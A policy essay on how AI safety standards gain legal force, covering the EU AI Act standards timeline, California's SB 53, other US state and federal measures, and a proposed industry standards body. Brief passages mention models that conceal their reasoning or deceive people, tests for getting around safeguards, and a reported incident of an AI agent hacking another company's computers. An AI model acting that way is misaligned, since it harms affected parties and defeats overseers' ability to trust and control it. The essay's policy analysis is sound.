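People who would rather rely on testing argue that requiring explainability can rule out more accurate models. Suppose a simple model that anyone can follow wrongly refuses 8% of reliable borrowers, and a complex one refuses 5%. Among 10,000 reliable borrowers, the simple model would turn away 300 more. Many of them would probably rather have the loan than a clear explanation of the refusal. Even supporters of strict rules see a large role for tests. Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), in *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*, rated explainability as very important, but thought that independent testing against clear benchmarks would often be enough, with no need to inspect the code or training data.

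Their case is stronger still if explanations make people trust wrong answers. The evidence on this is mixed. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites studies in which people followed mistaken AI advice, especially when the explanations were too complex or hid uncertainty. It also cites a study in which causal explanations helped people notice errors. Earlier research described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) offers a reason for the difference, which is that explanations stop people from accepting bad advice only when they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A paragraph of confident prose rarely does this, but a list of the debts the bank counted does, because the applicant can compare it with her own records.

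This evidence counts against bad explanations, not against a duty to explain. The duty is justified for decisions about individuals, because no test result can replace the chance to correct a mistake. It does not require a simple model, since a bank can find valid counterfactuals for a complex one by running it again with changed inputs. The decision to release a frontier model should depend mostly on tested performance. A developer should not be able to make up for a failed safety test by explaining convincingly why the model failed.

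### What a standard could require today

A standard could already require developers to document their systems and keep logs that let investigators reconstruct a decision. It could also require them to state who each explanation is for and what those people should be able to do with it. These requirements would only check paperwork, but missing records are hard to replace after an accident.

The standard could also require companies to test counterfactual explanations before sending them out. An auditor could take 300 of a bank's refusal letters at random, change each application as the letter describes, and run the model again. If all 300 refusals become approvals, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the bank's letters are false. The bank would have to keep the version of the model that made each decision. The standard should also exclude advice that nobody can follow,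 such as being ten years younger.

A standard could require developers to report how much a model's written explanations help an observer predict its behaviour, and how often they mislead, on cases chosen by someone other than the developer. The scores vary too much by subject to set a universal pass mark yet. Companies that give explanations to doctors or loan officers could also run a trial in which some of the AI's answers are deliberately wrong. If staff accept more of the wrong answers with explanations than without them, the explanations are doing harm.

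Inspectors cannot yet verify that the reasons a large model gives for an answer are what caused it, or that its explanations will stay faithful in the rare case where an error would be catastrophic. Nobody can reliably confirm that a model with a motive to conceal its reasons has disclosed them. A regulator can use a model's account of its own aims to decide what to test next, but should not accept it as evidence that the model is safe to release.

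## How standards gain legal force in Europe and the United States

Even a good test does not bind developers until a public authority backs it. The European Union has passed a law that depends on standards, most of which are not ready. California, New York and Illinois have given legal force to the safety documents developers write for themselves. The US federal government has held back particular models without publishing any standard for them to meet.

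### From the AI Act to a presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. A company that makes hiring software could write its procedures from the relevant article and still not know whether a regulator would accept them. A harmonised standard removes most of that doubt. The first standard for the Act to have gone through every stage covers quality management.

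The process starts when the European Commission sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC. It made its original request in 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, and later revised it to fit the final law. Under the revised request, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers, but only once the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal. The requirements include risk management, logging, robustness and cybersecurity.

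JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts. Europe's national standards bodies vote and comment on each finished draft at a stage called enquiry, and a formal vote normally follows. JTC 21 was about to send its quality management draft to enquiry in late October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

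When CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the standard "changes everything", the standard had no legal effect yet, because the Commission still had to check it against the Act. The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal on 14 October, three months after its adoption. A company that followed the standard could claim the presumption of conformity only after that citation.

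EN 18286 is a management standard that covers governance, documentation and control over a system from design to retirement. It sets no limit on how often the system may fail. The standards that deal more directly with robustness and reliability are further behind in development.

| Subject | Document | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
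| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026, with publication forecast for January 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026, with publication forecast for May 2027 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Two new projects | Work started in August 2026 |

The prefix "pr" marks a draft. The entries for the three drafts come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. The forecasts date from June 2026.

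### Late standards and postponed duties

The logging draft was due to go to enquiry in February 2025 but went more than 15 months late. The cybersecurity draft was about eight months late. JTC 21 is writing many documents at once, with 35 still in development in the list Portail Qualité published in July 2026. It also had to start before the law was final, and it works by consensus among what CEN and CENELEC describe as the widest range of participants European AI standardisation has ever had.

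In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well at enquiry, the bodies could publish it without a formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

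Skipping the vote saves months, but a standard can then gain legal effect before its drafters have answered all the objections to it. It also weakens the claim that the standard represents a consensus, and consensus is a large part of the reason for using standards bodies. The time saved was not enough, since the cybersecurity and logging standards are both forecast for 2027.

The delay led the EU to postpone most high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. It did so through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (European Union, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The preamble to the package, formally titled *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), attributes the heavier burden on companies to the late arrival of the standards and of the national authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act needs.

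*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as machinery. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the new dates give the committee time to publish its standards.

The Commission first proposed a more flexible start date. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that duties for Annex III systems would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or substitutes for them were available, and no later than December 2027. The substitutes included common specifications, which the Commission can write itself. Companies would have known how to comply before they had to, but the people drafting the standards, many of whom work for those companies, would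 have had some influence over when the duties began. The final text uses fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are still missing.

That could easily happen. If JTC 21 publishes the logging standard at the end of May 2027 and the Commission again takes three months to cite it, companies will have about three months to adopt it. The timing looks worse for the accuracy and robustness standards. The quality management standard took almost a year to go from enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, the two new projects would have to reach enquiry by about the end of 2026, less than five months after they began, to be cited in time.

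Until a standard is available, each company has to defend its own method of compliance, which is easier for a large developer with a legal department than for a small one. Most developers of Annex III systems also assess their own systems before selling them, so when a requirement is vague, they must decide both what the law means and whether they have met it.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight changes made by the omnibus. As well as delays, the omnibus brought new prohibitions and a wider enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

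### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on a system's intended purpose, so they are hard to apply to a model that can both write poetry and screen job applicants. The Act therefore sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. All of them must document their models and have a copyright policy. Developers whose models pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk on the scale of a whole society or market, must also evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

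No harmonised standard covers these duties yet, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills the gap. Independent experts wrote it in 2025 with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission endorsed it. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. A developer that signs can show that it meets those duties by following the code, and the AI Office mainly checks whether it does. One that refuses must explain how its own methods achieve the same result, and can expect more questions. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity, though it works in a similar way. Signing doesn't protect a company that then ignores the code.

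The code's safety chapter is much more detailed than the promises companies made in Seoul, but each signatory still writes its own framework and decides what level of risk is acceptable, subject to questions from the AI Office. The code therefore creates a common procedure but only a partly common standard, since two signatories could set different limits for the same danger and both comply.

European rules cover more dangers than American ones, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The US bills all concentrate on disasters such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, while the European rules also cover harms to society, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

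### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. The law doesn't specify which standards, so it doesn't depend on a standards committee finishing its work.

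A committee analysis for the California State Assembly (2025) notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for what companies disclose. Companies must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company could probably comply by explaining that it makes very little use of NIST's guidance.

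Developers also have to publish the results of their risk assessments and protect whistleblowers. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, they report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They also send it regular summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. The public sees only an anonymized annual summary of the incidents. If the federal government creates a suitable reporting standard, the office can accept compliance with that instead.

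Under the law, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty against a developer that ignores its own framework. Previously, the developer risked only embarrassment. It can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law therefore allows changes like Anthropic's in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to hold back training without adequate safeguards.

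Punishing only broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that outside experts will make 500 attempts to attack each new model, but they make only 400 before release. Another promises "appropriate testing" and makes 50 attempts. The first developer has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't, even though the first made eight times as many attempts. A law requiring at least 200 attempts, for example, would penalize only the second.

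Newsom vetoed SB 53's stronger predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and put duties on companies that rent out computing power. Early versions of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions. Under the final version, the Department of Technology instead recommends changes to the legislature, which must pass another law to adopt them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Amendments to SB 53 also limited the duty to have a framework to large developers, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

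The main complaint about SB 53 is that nobody routinely checks what companies report. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

In September 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident, the law's first serious test, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both bills, thought the narrower law had been a mistake. The law's definitions focus on deaths, injuries and enormous losses. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers may cause none of these, but the break-in is an early warning that a regulator would want.

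### What California has learned in a year

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, valued SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Supporters never presented it as a complete set of safety rules. Singer and Phillips-Robins also worked on *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a longer Carnegie Endowment report with 13 authors.

Regulating too early may write a bad method into law, but waiting too long may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to avoid both problems by letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies a role in checking it. Officials still have to decide how detailed a framework must be, which companies the rules should cover, and which incident reports need attention first.

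These questions are reasonable, but most of them concern trust. The report concludes that California needs to become better at evaluating AI models and to get enough information about serious incidents. This fits ARI's criticism better than the title suggests, since a state that cannot test a model has to rely on the company's description of it. The report also recommends that California prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

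The authors know the subject unusually well and are close to the institutions they discuss. Since working on the report, one has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves are a reminder of how few people have the knowledge to check these companies, though they don't make the recommendations wrong.

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced several more AI bills, including AB 1 and SB 27, neither of which is law. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes AB 1 as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been. SB 27 goes much further and would limit how much computing power developers can devote to AI research and development.

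### New York and Illinois

Soon after Newsom signed SB 53, Kumayama, Levi and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that other states might follow. Two states have since done so. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. Like California's law, both require large developers to write and publish a safety framework.

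New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, but New York's law lacks California's protection for whistleblowers. A more important difference is that Illinois requires developers to have an outside party assess them. New York's bill originally did too, but CSIS reports that the requirement was dropped after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. New York and California now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

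Illinois has therefore dealt with part of the problem that ARI identified in California, because an auditor can discover that a company skipped the tests in its framework. But if the auditor can only check the developer against its own framework, the audit has the same weakness as the one in the Joint Commitment of September 2026, since even a careful audit may find nothing wrong when the framework is vague.

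CSIS sees a consensus among the sets of rules it compared, including the European code and the Seoul commitments. All of them call for a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risk and some publication. Proposals that go further, such as the compulsory shutdown switch in SB 1047, have mostly failed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

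Legislators have agreed on the kind of document a developer must write, but little about what it must contain. They may not have been able to agree on more. This agreement makes frameworks easier to compare, but each large developer still has its own set of rules.

### CAISI and the June executive order

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. The federal government's main technical body for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which sits within NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it. CAISI tests models for dangerous capabilities and other threats to national security, but it cannot set binding rules.

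CAISI's access to models depends on agreements with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the early agreements gave the government access to major models before and after release but did not provide for telling the public about the tests. A developer could therefore pass CAISI's tests without its customers or rivals learning which tests it had passed.

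NIST is also building tools that a future standard could use. In July 2026 it introduced an evaluation programme that grades models on its own data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). That should make it harder to tune a model to the test.

The ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software vulnerabilities alarmed officials in April 2026 and created pressure for stronger measures. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, talked about a process under which powerful models would be released only after being proved safe. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June was much milder.

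The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop secret benchmarks of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, uses these benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". NIST, the agency that normally develops measurement standards, is only one of the bodies consulted.

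Developers of covered models may then join a voluntary framework. They can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and help officials choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

The Congressional Research Service said dangerous models could escape review if a major developer did not take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short. The order is also almost entirely about cybersecurity, so a model could be unreliable, impossible to explain and easy to trick into giving dangerous advice about chemistry without meeting the NSA's definition.

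Secrecy is another problem. A developer that doesn't know a test's threshold cannot design a model to stay below it, and an outsider cannot tell whether officials apply it equally. Still, there is good reason to keep some cyber tests classified, since publishing them could help attackers.

### Export controls and "de facto licensing"

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could stop a release without a licensing law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. According to CSIS, the directive blocked access for people who are not US citizens. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were US citizens. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban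 chaotic and suggested that it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. The models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication *Lawfare*.

The next case was OpenAI, which introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June after sharing their names with the government. OpenAI said officials had asked it to limit the release, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. Lee (2026) had concluded in June, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, that Anthropic was not a special case.

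Conner makes the fullest argument for this label in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written for the Center for American Progress, a think tank usually close to the Democratic Party. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that officials decide which models to examine, who may see them early and when the public gets them. Every developer also knows that the government has just taken Anthropic's best products off the market, which makes its requests hard to refuse.

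CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that the administration finished the details of the voluntary framework in August but did not publish them. The details were still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, when Conner's *Lawfare* article appeared. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether companies that joined could still share models with other governments.

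The release of GPT-5.6 can fairly be called "de facto licensing", because the model reached the public only after the government agreed. The term fits the wider system less well. The executive order rejects licensing, OpenAI formally complied with a request, and two cases in one month do not prove that every later model needed permission. An ordinary licence also has published conditions, a decision deadline and an appeal process, none of which is visible here. CSIS interprets the same events as showing the limits of a policy that still opposes regulation.

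The missing conditions matter most for the argument about standards. If a drug company fails to get approval, it can compare its trial with the published requirements and try again. An AI developer that has to wait learns that officials are not yet satisfied, but not which improvement would satisfy them, and other developers learn nothing that would help them make a safer model.

Conner acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he mainly worries that a president could use the same discretion to reward friends and punish critics. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's work for the military. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider habit of governing by executive discretion instead of ordinary rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the outcome a "shadow AI policy"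 that affects the industry without setting out the rules.

### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can turn this into a national system with public rules, and it has not done so. The most developed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would set out transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models. For three years, it would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. As of December 2026, its sponsors had not formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

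Other bills deal with parts of the problem. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require some systems to be evaluated before use. Conner describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with frontier risks and with the government's power to restrict models. He wants any such power to be temporary, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

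Overriding state laws is the hardest part of the bargain. One national rule would spare developers from meeting different deadlines and definitions in each state. But if the federal rule required only disclosure, Illinois could lose its compulsory audits and gain little in return. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. CSIS recommends treating the state laws as experiments and building the federal law from the parts that work.

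### Who writes, who checks and what a breach costs

The same developer can face all of these systems at once.

| System | Who writes the content | Who checks | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | JTC 21, at the Commission's request | Usually the developer before sale, then national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
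| EU, general-purpose models | Independent experts wrote the code, and each signatory writes its own framework | The AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, New York and Illinois | Each developer | State officials, relying mostly on reports, with outside auditors in Illinois | In California, up to $1 million per violation |
| US federal government | The NSA sets a secret cyber threshold, and no public standard exists | CAISI and security agencies | No fine under the order, but officials can restrict a model |

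For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than an hour's revenue, while the European maximum is $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. A company that could gain a week on its rivals by skipping a test might well accept the California penalty, but would think much harder about risking the European one. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but European fines for breaching most duties on high-risk AI systems cannot apply until December 2027.

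Anthropic could not sell its two most advanced models for 19 days in June. It could still sell its other models, so the loss is not directly comparable with a fine on total revenue. But a developer planning its next release has more reason to worry about intervention by the Commerce Department than about enforcement by California's attorney general, even though only California has published the rules it would enforce.

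## Standards written by the industry and the risk of capture

AI developers know more than anyone else about how their models fail, which makes them obvious candidates to write safety standards. But they also profit from rules that are easy for them to meet and hard for their competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulated firms shape the rules for their own benefit, which can happen even if officials draft them.

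A standard that companies write themselves can still be regulator-backed. American stockbrokers have worked under such an arrangement for decades, and several leading AI developers want to copy it.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a broker that dislikes the rules cannot leave and stay in business. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and fees from the industry fund most of FINRA's work.

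FINRA's examiners visit each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and ban individual brokers from the industry. In 2021, in what was then its largest penalty, it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, including compensation, for misleading customers and for outages that left them unable to trade. That was about 7% of Robinhood's 2020 revenue.

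The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. A new FINRA rule normally takes effect only after the SEC has published it for comment and approved it. The SEC also inspects FINRA, and a firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The industry pays for FINRA's daily work but cannot quietly relax a rule. A regulator also backed INPO, the nuclear operators' body, though the link was much looser.

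In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the case. The court reasoned that a private body probably cannot lawfully use that much government power without supervision.

Supervision does not always work. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud for many years while his brokerage belonged to FINRA's predecessor, where he had held senior posts. Much of the fraud took place in an advisory business outside that body's authority. The SEC had authority over the advisory business but missed the fraud despite repeated warnings.

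### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis proposed an AI standards body modelled on FINRA. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, one of the companies the plan would bind.

The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would submit these models for review up to 30 days before release, the same maximum as in the June executive order. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It could also look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.

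Developers would help design the first tests, which the body would update perhaps every three months. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that nobody could tune a model to pass them. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid staff and a lot of computing power.

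Review would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The requirement could also cover foreign and open-weight models, but models below the frontier threshold would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

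In the voluntary stage, a developer could fail the tests and still release its model, so the standard would become regulator-backed only in the compulsory stage. Hassabis expects that stage to follow quickly, but he doesn't give a date or say who would decide that the tests were ready. A developer that wanted to avoid compulsory tests could keep finding faults in the voluntary ones.

The timing of the review is another weakness. The AI Security Institute warned in October 2026 that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A company could use a powerful model internally for months before the 30 days began.

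### From a federal plan to a private one

The White House was interested at first. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled.

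Two accounts of the same press report give different reasons for the order's failure. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, attributes it to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stan writes that the order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. Both could be true, since officials who already had doubts may have listened to the two executives.

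The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did any more. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies had begun talking before Amodei called on 12 September for companies to coordinate testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days after that call, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and had provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

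李 lists its planned functions:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. CAISI, the federal testing centre, already does some of this, but some group members doubt it has enough resources. Membership was also undecided. The group did not expect Meta and many open-source developers to face the first assessments, though they might later if their models reached the Authority's thresholds. Stan adds that nobody had set out what enforcement powers the Authority would have.

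The people under discussion to lead the group included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. A well-known chief executive could resist pressure from the founding companies, but not for long if those companies could dismiss her or stop paying.

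The founders hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but no launch had been made public by 6 December. According to Stan, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the administration's AI task force to hire external auditors by 31 December. If they meet that voluntary deadline, they will probably choose their auditors before the Authority can certify any.

Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the task force's chair, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. This permission would be much weaker than the laws behind FINRA because it would not oblige anyone to join.

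| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nearly all firms that trade for the public | Nobody at first, later every developer that deploys a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
| Who pays | The industry | Mostly the industry | Not announced |
| Who governs | A board on which public members outnumber industry members | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Undecided |
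| Who checks | FINRA's own examiners | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Outside testers and auditors, and possibly the Authority |
| Penalty | Fines, suspension or expulsion | In the compulsory stage, no US deployment | Not announced |
| Public supervisor | The SEC | The federal government | None |

The Authority keeps FINRA's basic idea that an industry should organise and develop its own common rules, but companies have no legal duty to join, no public body supervises it, and it may have no penalties. The lack of a supervisor matters most, because a supervisor could make membership compulsory and impose penalties. Without one, a founding company could leave after a bad assessment, or the founders could agree to weaken a test that all of them were about to fail.

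The Authority's standards could still gain some legal force indirectly. A developer that wrote the Authority's tests into its safety framework could face a penalty in California for skipping them, though it could later remove the tests from the framework.

### Paying for one's own examination

The most common objection to these plans is that the companies would pay the people who judge them. In their July article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that wanted to sell a bundle of mortgages paid a rating agency to judge the bundle's safety, and could go to another agency if the first seemed likely to be strict. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

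FINRA's members also pay for their own examinations, but they cannot choose a different examiner or withhold their fees, and no single firm pays for a large part of the budget. If the Authority were the only body of its kind, it might keep developers from choosing another examiner, but it would find it harder to stop them from withholding fees or to avoid relying on a few large contributors. If three companies paid equal shares of a $300 million budget, for example, the Authority would lose $100 million when one left. A compulsory charge on every frontier developer would be safer, but only a government can impose one.

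Having more public than industry members on the board, as FINRA does, also helps. But the authors warn of "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from public priorities. For example, a professor might join as an independent expert and later take consulting work from a developer, while still counting toward the board's public majority.

A developer can also limit what outside evaluators see, because they currently get access at the company's discretion, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. Even an evaluator with plenty of funding from a neutral source would learn little about a model that the developer refused to share.

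### Who can afford to comply

Companies can also capture a standard by making it too strict for others to meet. If each assessment cost a developer $10 million, it would take 0.1% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. The large company may be happy to pay if the cost keeps smaller competitors out of the market.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails and, according to The Straits Times, described the dispute as "over who writes them, who gets to participate". Gomez competes with these companies and so has his own reasons to oppose them, but some others in the industry have similar worries. 李 reports a concern that the Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source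 developers.

Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier. This would protect most start-ups and university researchers for now, but AI gets cheaper to build every year, so small developers can eventually build what only the largest companies could before. If the threshold stays fixed, more of them will have to pay for an assessment. If it rises with the best models, they can skip review for a model as dangerous as one that needed it two years earlier. It would be better to charge small developers less for the same test. FINRA similarly bases part of its fees on a firm's revenue.

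Open-weight developers also complain that they might be unable to follow a rule written for products that stay on the developer's own computers. Hassabis wants developers to work with the standards body to fix serious weaknesses found after release, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But that difficulty strengthens the case for testing open-weight models before release, since it may be impossible to fix them afterward. Open-weight developers would have good reason to object if closed developers wrote the rules without them and later applied those rules to them, which could happen under the current plan for the Authority.

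### Who sits on the committee

Companies also influence standards bodies that they did not set up. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act. A little over half of the committee's roughly 140 members came from companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten came from civil society.

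These figures show who attended the meetings, but not whose arguments were accepted. A consultant who works for hospitals may want stricter rules than a software company. But a large developer can pay several people to attend meetings for years, while a charity may struggle to send one, so a simple count may understate the companies' advantage.

Defenders of industry-written standards usually argue that committees need people who understand the technology, and that many of those people work for developers. This is a good reason to include developers' employees but a weak reason to give them a majority. In the European process, national standards bodies and the European Commission later check the committee's work. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no such public check.

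A few extra votes can decide what a standard contains. In 1980 the US National Fire Protection Association was about to change its National Electrical Code, which many local governments turn into law, to allow plastic tubing for electrical wires. Makers of steel tubing, who would have lost sales, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change at its annual meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastics manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel company that led the recruiting was not immune from antitrust law.

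### When cooperation breaks antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually accept common technical standards if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition. An agreement to run the same test for biological risks would therefore probably be lawful. An agreement to delay new models would carry much more legal risk, because it would restrict what customers can buy.

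A safety motive may not be enough to make such an agreement legal. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. AI developers that agreed to slow down because competition makes them careless would be relying on a similar argument, though they could point to much larger dangers.

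Government supervision can protect an industry body's rules from antitrust liability. The New York Stock Exchange once ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer without telling him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held the exchange liable, partly because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 the court let the exchange fix its members' commissions because Congress had given the SEC power over commission rates.

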